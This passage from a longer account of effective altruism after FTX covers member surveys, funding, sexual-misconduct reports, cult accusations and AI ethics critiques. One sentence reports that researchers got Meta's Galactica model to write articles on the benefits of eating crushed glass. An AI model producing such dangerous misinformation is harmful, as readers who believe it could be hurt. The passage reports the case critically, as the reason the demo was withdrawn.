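Another embarrassment followed in December 2022, when the press reported that Effective Ventures had bought Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue. It had paid about £15 million that spring, with money from Open Philanthropy rather than FTX. At $4,000 for each life saved, the same sum spent on bednets would have saved nearly 5,000 people. Whatever its merits, the purchase looked bad for a movement that asked ordinary people to give away a tenth of their income. Defenders replied that retreats can change careers and that a charity can resell a building. Effective Ventures put the abbey up for sale in 2024.

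In January 2023 Nick Bostrom publicly apologized for a 1996 email to an online discussion group in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. He said that he completely repudiated the email, but many readers thought the apology evasive because he didn't clearly reject the idea of genetic differences in intelligence between races. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. The email was older than effective altruism, but Bostrom had done more than almost anyone to make existential risk an academic subject, and critics who already suspected the field of elitism could now cite the email.

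### What the surveys found

The collapse hurt the movement's reputation most among its own members. Rethink Priorities surveyed them in December 2022, and its *FTX Community Response Survey Results* describes the fall in their satisfaction as "significant, but small". West (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, puts the fall at half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, leaving an average of about 7.5.

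Calling the drop in ratings "small" understates it. Jamie Elsey, replying to West, looked at the 951 people who had given the movement a rating for both before and after the collapse. The rating fell for 43%, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Of those whose rating fell, two thirds lowered it by only one point. Elsey calculated an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which statisticians usually class as medium. Another reader thought respondents used only a short part of the scale, because people who would rate the movement three out of ten have mostly left it and don't answer its surveys.

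Members lost more confidence in the leaders than in the movement. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leadership, and about half had new concerns about its central organisations. Still, 47% thought the community had responded well to the crisis, while 21% disagreed. About a year later, a follow-up survey by Rethink Priorities found that trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours was slightly lower than just after the collapse, though the change for 80,000 Hours could have been due to chance. By then, 41% agreed that effective altruism had a "vacuum of leadership", while 22% disagreed, and 46% wanted the community to change more than it had.

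Students seemed hardly to have noticed the collapse of FTX. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers asked students on several campuses what effective altruism was and where they had heard of it. Of the 233 who had come across the movement, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. University organisers rated their worry about how other students saw their group at only 3.8 out of 10. The interview questions were a weak test of reputational damage, however, because a student could describe effective altruism correctly, remember hearing about it in a lecture, and still think less of it because of FTX.

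About 99% of Americans who had heard of effective altruism did not mention FTX. Their attitudes to the movement were positive and may have improved after the collapse. The small group who knew about both rated effective altruism about 1.5 standard deviations lower than people who knew only about the movement. This is a very large gap, but the estimate is highly uncertain. FTX may not have caused all of the difference, because some of this group may already have disliked the movement.

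That small group probably includes many of the journalists, investors, officials and technology workers whose opinions affect the movement's access and hiring. For an AI safety group that wants to hire engineers or advise a senator, they matter more than the millions who have never heard of effective altruism, but no survey covered them separately. West had heard that the collapse had "unusually spooked" people in policy and found this plausible, but suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared. A reader guessed that AI researchers and people in Bay Area technology circles had reacted much worse than the public.

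### Money and attendance since

The loss of FTX's own donations was by far the largest financial effect. Fundraisers told West that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding movement building, while a few others gave more to fill the gap. West guessed that the collapse had hardly hurt fundraising for particular causes and had mildly to moderately hurt fundraising for the community itself. By October 2023, the effects looked worse. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) combined figures on donations, pledges, web traffic and events, and reported a "clear and sizable deterioration" across a variety of measures.

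The Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes shrank moderately in 2023 and 2024 and then recovered. Li and colleagues report that attendance at EA Global, the movement's main conference series, rose 28%, from 2,294 in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025. Attendance at smaller regional conferences rose from 2,866 to 3,238, which they report as a 20% increase, although the correct figure from their counts is 13%. The centre's like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4%, so higher spending alone does not explain the growth. Activity on the EA Forum was flat, with 1,809 regular readers who also posted or commented in 2024 and 1,798 in 2025. The recovery seems to have come mostly from new people attending events, and less from renewed enthusiasm among people already active online.

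In November 2026 Zachary Robinson, the head of the centre, told AFP, "We're on an up right now," and pointed to attendance at the October conference in New York, eNCA reported. He thought recent attacks on the movement had made people curious about it. His organisation exists to make the movement grow, so he has reason to be optimistic, but the 2025 figures support him.

FTX still divides effective altruists. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced in September 2026 that Ellison, who had served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud, was working for Manifund, a funding platform with close ties to the movement. She had used the pseudonym "Carol" there for two months. Austin Chen wrote that FTX had harmed its users, himself included, and had damaged a movement he cared about. But he also wrote that he believed in redemption and felt indebted to the Future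 Fund, which had paid for the retreat that first drew him into the movement. The appointment caused "considerable uproar", according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026).

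## Living, working and dating in one community

On 3 February 2023, less than three months after FTX went bankrupt, TIME published the accounts of seven women connected to effective altruism who said they had experienced sexual misconduct, ranging from harassment to assault. The women partly blamed the way people in the movement lived. Members, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, often worked together, shared houses and dated each other, and someone they met at a party might later decide whether they got a grant or a job.

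### Houses, offices and parties

Rents in the Bay Area are high, and many young people who move there to work on AI share large houses. TIME described a Victorian house in San Francisco whose residents included AI researchers, rationalists and startup founders. About a third were effective altruists. A man and a woman ran the house, signing the lease, handling the rent and arranging who moved in and out. The house had no formal connection to effective altruism but regularly hosted its events.

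Some workplaces are shared too. In Berkeley, staff from several AI safety organisations work in an office called Constellation, and Oliver Habryka's team runs Lighthaven, a former inn where rationalists and effective altruists hold conferences and parties. This is a great help to someone who arrives knowing nobody, but a newcomer who falls out with a housemate can lose a home, friends and a source of job introductions at once.

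An AI researcher who writes as Lucretia and was one of TIME's sources advises women to be extremely cautious about shared houses where a few men control the lease and have money and influence. She thinks women may be safer at ordinary companies, which have HR departments and expect professional behaviour.

### Polyamory

Polyamory means being open to more than one romantic or sexual relationship at a time, with the knowledge and consent of everyone involved. A "polycule" is a network of people linked by such relationships. Some early rationalists thought that most people were monogamous only by default, and that many would choose something else if they designed their relationships deliberately.

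Nobody knows how common polyamory is in effective altruism. A former data scientist in the movement told TIME that he estimated about 30%. A polyamorous woman in the Bay Area wrote anonymously that she had heard an estimate of "maybe 60%" for effective altruists there, but she didn't say who had made it or how. She added that most effective altruists are not polyamorous, and that the practice is much less common in London and Oxford and quite rare in poorer countries.

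The two guesses are hard to reconcile. If a tenth of effective altruists lived in the Bay Area and 60% of them were polyamorous, about 27% of those living elsewhere would have to be polyamorous for the overall share to be 30%. That seems too high if her description of other places is right.

Several of TIME's sources said that polyamory made it easier for men with influence over careers to recruit younger women into relationships they didn't really want. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had moved to San Francisco after discovering the movement as a student in India, said that men at informal gatherings had tried to persuade her to join a polycule three times in one year. She said that when she declined, they shamed or pressured her and described monogamy as less enlightened.

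The anonymous writer recognised some of this pressure from her own experience. Polyamory was more common among high-status members, so newcomers could feel they ought to try it even when nobody meant to push them. People new to it also found it hard to tell ordinary jealousy from a sign that a partner was treating them badly. She still defended polyamory for people it suited, and pointed out that many monogamous people made unfair remarks about it.

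### How members find partners

The community built a matchmaking site, reciprocity.io, from an idea by Katja Grace, who also led large surveys of AI researchers. Users see a list of their Facebook friends who are on the site and tick the ones they would like to meet or date. The site notifies two people if they tick the same option for each other, and otherwise keeps their ticks secret.

This spares people from having to turn down unwanted invitations, but it works only if they tick honestly. Someone who ticked every name would learn who was interested in them, while misleading everyone the site matched them with. The site also can't introduce strangers. It served a Bay Area rationalist community of little more than 100 people until an organiser posted the link in effective altruist Facebook groups, after which a few hundred more people joined and the site crashed.

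Some effective altruists write "date me" documents, public web pages, often very long, describing themselves and the partner they want. In late 2023 Manifold, a prediction-market company, opened a dating site where other users could bet on whether two people would end up together. Members have also suggested speed dating and singles events. Supporters argued that frugal vegans who give away much of their income are easier to live with if their partner shares those values. Opponents thought organised matchmaking would make the movement more inward-looking and would soon run short of women.

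The shortage of women can also make a party tiring for them, even if no man there approaches more than one person. If a party has 70 men and 30 women, roughly the balance in the movement, and every man politely asks out one woman, the women receive an average of 2.3 invitations each. The men would average only 0.4 if every woman asked out one man.

Work events are a particular problem, because a woman who accepts a meeting may reasonably wonder whether the man is interested in her work. At EA Global conferences, people use an app to book one-to-one meetings about careers and research, and the Centre for Effective Altruism tells them not to request meetings for romantic or sexual reasons. The forum post *I'm a 22-year-old woman involved in Effective Altruism* describes a man at a conference afterparty who talked about booking a meeting with someone because he found her attractive. The woman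 who wrote it had also heard that some men had made a list ranking the Bay Area effective altruists they wanted to sleep with.

### A grantmaker, an applicant and a shared partner

Suppose Anna decides on grants at a small fund. She is dating Ben, who is also dating Clara, and Clara asks the fund for $50,000 to study AI safety for a year. Anna and Clara have never dated, so a rule that covers only a grantmaker's own partners would not apply. But Anna knows that a refusal would upset Ben, who might have to help Clara with her rent. Anna may also be jealous of Clara. These feelings could make her too generous or too harsh, and she may not know which.

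Anna can leave the decision to a colleague, but one lives in Clara's house, another used to date Ben, and a third has no tie to Clara but works next to Anna every day. Clara could apply elsewhere if there were a dozen similar funders, but AI safety has only a few.

The next table shows how quickly these connections multiply in a hypothetical community of 200 people who date only each other, with a fund that receives 40 applications a year from them. An application counts as a conflict if the applicant is the grantmaker's partner or a partner's partner.

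| | Everyone has one partner | Everyone has three partners |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmaker's partners | 1 | 3 |
| Partners' other partners | 0 | 6 |
| Share of the other 199 people | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Expected conflicts a year | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The grantmaker faces a conflict of interest about once every five years if everyone has one partner, and nearly twice a year if everyone has three, not counting friends and housemates. This result doesn't require polyamory, because each person would have the same nine links if everyone had dated three people one after another, though most would be to former partners or their exes. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is a real example of a disclosed conflict of interest that didn't involve polyamory.

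Ordinary employers have rules for relationships that create conflicts of interest. A manager cannot supervise a partner, and a charity may tell staff who work with donors not to date large donors. Anyone who prefers the relationship can change jobs. These rules work less well in tiny organisations. If the head of a five-person charity is dating an employee, assigning the employee a new manager changes little, because that manager still reports to the head. People in the movement also change jobs often, so a couple with no conflict of interest this year may have one next year.

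### What TIME reported

TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Most of the alleged misconduct took place in the Bay Area, but the women who alleged it also described incidents in three other states and abroad. TIME checked their accounts with other people involved and with friends they had told soon afterwards, and against messages and documents from the time. These checks are good evidence that the women hadn't invented their stories later, but weaker evidence about what happened in private. TIME cited no court ruling on any of the allegations.

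The accounts differed greatly in seriousness. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher, said that when she was a 22-year-old student, a prominent man in her field, nearly twice her age, defended "pedophilic relationships" to her over dinner as a way to pass on knowledge. Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had told her about it. Another woman said an influential effective altruist had her flown to Britain for a job interview, put her up in his home and made a sexual remark when she arrived. Later that month, a trustee of Effective Ventures identified himself as the man in this account, apologised and resigned. Effective Ventures said it would hire a law firm to examine his behaviour and how its staff had handled the matter.

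Several women said the community's response had hurt them as much as the original misconduct. In November 2022, Gopalakrishnan wrote on the EA Forum that the movement's culture put women at risk. She took the post down after one commenter called it "bigoted" against polyamorous people and another thought it would "pollute the epistemic environment".

TIME's most detailed case comes from the Victorian house in San Francisco. In late 2021 an ex-girlfriend accused the man who ran the house of sexual misconduct. The woman who ran it with him took the accusation seriously and said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. He denied both claims and said his co-leader was using them to take control of the house. Police confirmed that both women had filed reports.

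The residents used a shared document to discuss what to do. One wrote that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, which implied "a probability between 27% and 96%" of living with someone who had done something horrible. The figures fit a group of 31 people, in which the chance that at least one has committed sexual assault is 27% if the rate is 1% (1 − 0.99<sup>31</sup>) and 96% if it is 10%.

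The arithmetic is right, but it gives only the chance that any large house contains an offender, before anybody has complained. The residents needed to know how likely it was that one man had done what two women said, and the calculation left out their accusations. If 5% of men have committed an assault, and those men are twenty times as likely as others to be accused, a single accusation raises the probability that a man is an offender from 5% to about 51%. Those numbers are invented, and no such formula could settle the San Francisco case, but they show how much an accusation can matter even when the base rate is low.

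A mediator known in the community then held two or three video sessions. Both women remembered her casting doubt on their side of the story, and one recalled her saying they should never go to the police. The mediator told TIME that her words had been misrepresented, that she believed all the women, and that she often advised against involving the police because it could traumatise victims again. She recommended that both leaders of the house step down, but only the man did.

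In another dispute, the same mediator was dating the man whose case she was handling. She told TIME she didn't consider it an official mediation. She recommended coaching on sexual consent and no further consequences. The woman who had accused him said friends then began to break off contact with her. Someone with no personal tie to either of them should have handled the case, whether or not the accusation was true.

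Lucretia thinks mediation of this kind often protects rich and well-connected men. Communities that suffered from police violence developed "restorative justice", which seeks to repair harm without punishment, but wealthy founders rarely need protection from the police. She says mediators also exploit victims' empathy by presenting their wish for real consequences as a desire for revenge.

### Bloomberg's report

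A month later, Huet (2023) reported on a wider circle in *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article about the overlapping communities of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Eight women told her that harassment and abuse were common in these communities. Many had first come for the ideas, then were drawn into a social life of group-house parties and large group chats.

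Joseph was a source for both Bloomberg and TIME, so the two reports describe fewer than fifteen separate women. She told Huet that at 14 she had read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that it appealed to "smart outsiders". The reports support each other on how young some newcomers were and how completely their friendships and careers came to depend on one small network.

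Some organisations had already faced such cases. In 2018 the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, publicly admitted that it had mishandled accusations against a man who had volunteered at its events. It banned him from future events.

### Was it worse than elsewhere?

Julia Wise, who worked on community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She said it was hard to know whether the movement was worse than the rest of society, because it has no membership list and some of those accused had barely taken part in it.

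The number of complaints also doesn't show whether sexual harassment is more or less common among effective altruists than elsewhere. If the movement had about 6,500 active members, about 1,700 of them were women. If all 20 complaints came from different women, and every woman with cause to complain did so, about 1.2% of the women had cause each year. If only one in twenty complained, the figure was about 24%. The US National Academies estimated in 2018 that between 20% and 50% of women studying science, engineering or medicine had experienced sexual harassment, which they defined to include sexist remarks. A comparison would require a survey that asks effective altruists the same questions.

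Lucretia's account supports Wise in one respect, because she blames Silicon Valley as a whole, where rich men in AI and cryptocurrency have power over young women who need investors, jobs or visas. She wrote that she wanted to tell her story without "media distortions" and that she deeply loved parts of effective altruism. But she described abuse within a branch of AI safety, in Massachusetts as well as California, and said a Silicon Valley AI community had retaliated when she reported harm.

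Other members thought the discussion of base rates missed the point. The forum post *Effective altruism and the adjacent communities has a sexism problem* argues that the sexism lies in how people respond to reports, with unlimited empathy for the accused. That criticism could be right even if harassment were no more common than in other young, mostly male groups. The post also suggests that some people may call themselves "EA adjacent" to avoid responsibility for the community.

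Wise had described her own approach in August 2022. She tried to act against bad behaviour without unfairly harming anyone's reputation, and to give people "a second or third chance". She preferred private restrictions because they did less damage if an accusation was false. But women who don't hear about a restriction can't protect themselves, and neither accuser nor accused can easily show outsiders that the process was fair.

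In Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), a writer who belongs to the movement called the stories "horrifying and infuriating" and asked whether effective altruism could police itself. A private team at the movement's central charity was badly placed to investigate powerful people, some of whom might sit on the charity's board.

### The case for leaving people alone

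After the reports, some members proposed that effective altruists should stop dating each other or give up polyamory. *On Demandingness, Polyamory, and Effective Altruism*, a blog post by a polyamorous member, objects that the movement already influences how its members spend their money, what work they do and what they eat, and should have no say in whom consenting adults sleep with. The post compares the proposals to a rule against having children because parents have less time to improve the world. It also argues that ending a ten-year relationship is a large sacrifice, even if outsiders think the relationship odd.

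The same post accepts that grantmakers, charity executives and community organisers should take great care not to have sex with anyone they might later have power over, and that nobody should flirt at official events or their afterparties. It treats private house parties differently, even if most of the guests are effective altruists.

The distinction between official and private events is sensible but difficult to apply in the Bay Area. A student may go to a house party that the host considers private because a grantmaker will be there and she sees it as her best chance of getting a job. A rule for official events doesn't protect her there, so she has to rely on the grantmaker's restraint.

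Another defence is that friendship improves work. One freelancer, who was dating two other effective altruists, wrote that she trusted friends more, could be more honest with them and felt more motivated to do good work for them. She added that for most of history people had farmed, worshipped and married among the same neighbours. She admitted that employers in such a community may overlook better candidates whom they don't know socially. She had also found it hard for a while to think clearly about effective altruism's ideas, because every part of her life depended on the movement.

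### Is effective altruism a cult?

Several of TIME's sources described the community as cult-like. In December 2025 Torres published a long article titled "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult". Torres repeated the charge in a September 2026 article that begins with Sam Bankman-Fried and compares the movement's leaders to television preachers. But a group can do great harm without being a cult, so the charge needs a definition of "cult".

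In 1981 Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who studied political indoctrination, gave three marks of a cult, quoted in the blog post *Subordination of human experience to the claims of doctrine*: followers worship a charismatic leader, the group uses coercive persuasion, and the leader and an inner circle exploit the members. Bethany Burum, who teaches a class on cults at Harvard, uses two tests in the Harvard Gazette's *Think twice before saying cult* (2023): whether a group quickly moves people's beliefs away from those of the wider society, and whether its members act strikingly against their own and their families' interests. Writers on the EA Forum also consider how hard a group is to leave.

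| Test | Evidence that it fits | Evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Worship of one leader | Some members greatly admire Yudkowsky or MacAskill | No single leader; trust in leaders fell after FTX |
| Coercive persuasion | Intense retreats with few dissenting voices | Courses assign critics; people can go home |
| Exploitation by leaders | Women accused influential men of abuse | No evidence of an organised system |
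| Rapid change of beliefs | Some students converted within days or weeks | Most Americans now also see AI as a serious danger |
| Acting against one's interests | Members give away a tenth of their income or more | Many churches ask the same; many AI safety jobs pay well |
| High cost of leaving | Job, home and partner may all be in the movement | No formal penalty; most members don't live this way |

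The strongest evidence that the movement resembles a cult concerns recruitment and what members lose by leaving. In Cherwell's *The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me*, a former recruit recalls attending a conference in Berlin at barely 17, a month after first hearing of the movement, on a trip paid for with cryptocurrency money. Most of the people there cheerfully agreed that there was something fanatical about their hosts. Paying to fly a teenager to a conference so early looks like aggressive recruitment, but members of a real cult would be unlikely to admit its fanaticism so casually to a newcomer.

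*How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult* argues that nobody has to pay or swear an oath to join effective altruism, and that people who leave face no harassment or debt. *A hypothesis for why some people mistake EA for a cult* explains that a group can demand more obedience from members who would lose a great deal by leaving. Cults therefore make leaving harder on purpose, for instance by moving members away from home and cutting them off from their families. The paper finds no sign that effective altruism does this.

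That is a good reply to the claim that leaders run the movement as a cult, but a weaker one to the women in TIME, because having a lot to lose by leaving can keep people quiet even if nobody planned it. An engineer in Ohio who gives to malaria charities could leave the movement and lose almost nothing, while a researcher who lives in a group house, dates a housemate and works for a charity whose funder also supports her friends' employers has a lot to lose by accusing someone.

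The word "cult" fits some small groups around the movement much better. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, by a rationalist writer, finds the wider community "remarkably functional" but says that some groups within it became "wildly dysfunctional". The writer's interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. These ties may have made the interviewees more candid, but they also made the writer less detached. Prosecutors have linked one breakaway group, the Zizians, to several killings.

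Another group, Leverage Research, helped organise early effective altruist gatherings. *EA 1.0 vs EA 2.0* calls it a cult and claims it gained control of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018. A commenter replied that Leverage never took over the movement, and that the source cited for the claim doesn't make it. Ties to a troubled group are a fair reason to examine the people involved, but they don't show that thousands of other effective altruists belong to a cult.

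Torres has also called a wider set of ideas, including effective altruism, a new "secular religion" whose followers hope to build heaven themselves. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that people often accept one of these ideas without the others. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to merge with machines or settle other planets.

### From private lives to AI risk

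These stories soon became part of the argument about AI. Bloomberg covered the fear and the alleged abuse together in an article whose headline referred to an "obsession with the AI apocalypse". The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* listed castles, polyamory and TIME's allegations, and concluded that it was hard to consider them together "and not think: cult". That list mixes very different things. Polyamory among consenting adults isn't abuse, and neither it nor an expensive building meets any of the tests above.

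Interest revived in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Eight days later, in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) described the rationalists' history of "abusive experiments" and tales of salvation to readers who had just heard of the danger. He argued that this history mattered because people from that community were now asking for the public's trust. That same week, a podcast from the libertarian magazine Reason discussed whether effective altruism is a doom cult (*Is effective altruism really a doom cult?*, 2026). The New York Post also used "cult-like" in the headline of its attack on the movement (*The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*).

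In October, Gyges (2026) went much further in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, claiming that everyone in AI safety outside the Berkeley core is in effect a "smokescreen" for it and that "these people shouldn't make policy". That description of the field is false, because many of its researchers work in London or for governments. Coxon's knowledge of large models came from three years of helping to build them at OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than from a group house.

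How people behave at parties bears on how much power they should have, though it can't show whether an AI system will escape human control. Duncan asks who checks the people who offer to check AI, and a community that let a mediator handle her own boyfriend's case can't easily claim to check itself. Lucretia sees a more direct harm to safety research. She wanted to work on alignment but felt unsafe in the Bay Area, and moved to a research community in another city.

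## The critique from AI ethics

AI ethics scholars think effective altruism's money and ideas have changed AI research for the worse, and their objections do not depend on how people behaved in its group houses. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist whom Google had pushed out, made this case in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published on 30 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day the article appeared, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt.

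"Research priorities follow the funding," Gebru wrote. Billionaires close to the movement had paid for institutes, companies, university courses and prizes meant to prevent an AI apocalypse. One safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, advertised $100,000 in best-paper prizes, with the FTX Future Fund as a sponsor. Gebru had never seen such a sum in any academic discipline. She thought this money pulled the field towards ever more general systems, while released systems were already spreading hateful text and stereotypes. She preferred work like that of Te Hiku Media, which built language tools to help revive the Māori language and licenses its data so that Māori benefit first.

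Some of the connections she draws are weak. She presents OpenAI as an example of the movement's influence partly because two of its early backers, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, had spoken at effective altruism conferences. But she is right that the movement's donors were by then paying for much of the independent research on AI safety.

On the EA Forum, a member who reposted the essay proposed a database of "misinformation" about the movement. Another replied that this would waste time and put off thoughtful people. A third thought Gebru was wrong about the movement's motives but right about the harms, and suggested that effective altruists could best disprove her by working on those harms.

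### The letters of 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of ever larger language models.

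Gebru objected in a post that the letter's writers "basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper", according to ForkLog. The paper had warned that claiming "human-competitive intelligence" for language models was one of the biggest harms. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) explained in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that people who imagine a mind behind the text trust it too readily, and blame the machine for harm when they should blame the company that built it.

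Their statement listed three present harms that they thought the letter ignored: companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media flooding the world, and a few people gaining too much power. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. They also wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

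The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May and drew similar complaints. In June the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises.

Language models have become far more capable since 2023, so the charge of hype is weaker than it was then. The point about accountability doesn't depend on that charge, because a company can be to blame for what even a very capable system does.

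### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Gebru and colleagues wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with imagined utopias or apocalypses. Attention and money are limited, and this argument assumes that whatever goes to extinction risk is taken from present harms. That may be false, since the attention could come from subjects unrelated to AI, and people who start worrying about one danger of a technology may become more interested in its other dangers.

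Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the assumption on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

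Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same reading material affected their ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Repeat with 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | +0.12, uncertain |
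| Size of their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |

The labels account for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, because they registered 69 in advance and a few of so many will look significant by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the repeat study, whose results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

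This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also give nine out of ten to both kinds of risk, while an editor or a minister has to choose between them. Hoes put the finding carefully in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. Some defenders of the safety movement went further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

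### Budgets, laws and research

Critics were often more concerned with money and legislation than with public opinion. Public surveys don't measure how senators use their time or how foundations divide their budgets.

The argument that concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms is right only where that concern reduces the attention present harms receive, and this may differ from one institution to another. Suppose a committee planned five hearings on AI, all about present harms. If it has time for only five, and alarm about extinction leads it to spend two on that subject, present harms lose 40% of their time. But if the alarm persuades it to hold ten, with four about extinction, present harms get six hearings, one more than before.

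Funding for AI ethics doesn't seem to have fallen. In August 2023, after the publicity about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million to Gebru's institute and $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. That November, ten foundations announced $200 million for public-interest work on AI. Nobody knows what these foundations would have given without the extinction debate.

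Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and for several ethics organisations also rose after the spring of 2023. However, ChatGPT had made the public more interested in AI in general, so these searches could have risen even if other AI topics were drawing attention away from ethics.

The best figures on published research come from *Whose Safety?*, in which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it exceeded the number of ethics papers for the first time. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers rose from about 5% to 6%, although ethics might have grown faster if safety had not become fashionable.

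Government responses were mixed. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. President Biden's executive order, issued the same week, covered much more. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the order's idea of safety ranged from civil rights and lost jobs to biological weapons.

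Wang also contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with California's 2024 bill SB 1047, which was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. The contrast appears to show the shift critics feared, although the governor vetoed SB 1047 and, in the same month, signed laws against sexual deepfakes.

A more philosophical version of the argument holds that longtermists can't give present harms enough weight, whatever the evidence. In the AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that if someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people, no violation of a living person's rights can matter as much. They add that the 1% is an expert guess rather than an observed frequency, like that of heads in coin flips. They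 also think longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against any existential threat.

This is a fair criticism of strong longtermism, but many people who worry about AI don't hold that view. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and cares only about people alive today can still give AI priority, as the comparison with bednets showed. That person disagrees with AlgorithmWatch about how likely the disaster is, so dropping longtermism wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

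### Does fear of AI speed it up?

In her essay, Gebru also accused effective altruists of "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". The charge was that people who feared powerful AI decided that careful people should build it first, and founded or funded companies to do so, which then competed with each other.

The history supports much of this. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. OpenAI's founders set out to make advanced AI safe. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which Gebru says set off a race to build larger language models. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI promising more caution, and donors in or near the movement helped them compete with it. Musk signed the letter asking for a pause and announced xAI less than four months later.

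Gebru's examples also show the limits of the charge. Meta, which had no such origins, released a science model called Galactica in November 2022 and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because researchers got it to write articles on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Stability AI, a start-up that made image generators, called OpenAI's restrictions on realistic faces "paternalistic", and OpenAI then dropped them. Here a company that disliked safety measures put pressure on one that had adopted them. Worry about AI helped to create some of the leading companies, but there would still have been a race without them, though probably a slower one.

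Critics also say that the warnings work as advertising, because an executive who says a product might end the world is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all had something to sell, signed the statement on extinction. But many of the other signatories were academics with no product, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. The warnings also came with calls for governments to restrict the product, which is unusual for advertising.

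Fear may affect governments more than investors. Wang argues that talk of existential risk has fed a worry about China "winning" at AI, and that the resulting tension could raise the danger as much as reduce it. An official who believes that superintelligence is possible may conclude that AI development should slow down or that a rival must not build it first, and the people giving the warning can't control which conclusion officials draw.

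### What TESCREAL means

In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a broader theory of why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. Torres coined an acronym for seven ideologies and explained them that June in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

| Ideology | What it is, in Torres's account |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Using technology to turn humans into superior "posthumans" |
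| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s |
| Singularitarianism | Belief in a coming moment when technology advances beyond our understanding |
| Cosmism | Merging with machines, uploading minds and re-engineering the universe |
| Rationalism | The community around LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | Rationalist methods applied to ethics |
| Longtermism | Priority for the vast number of people who could exist in future |

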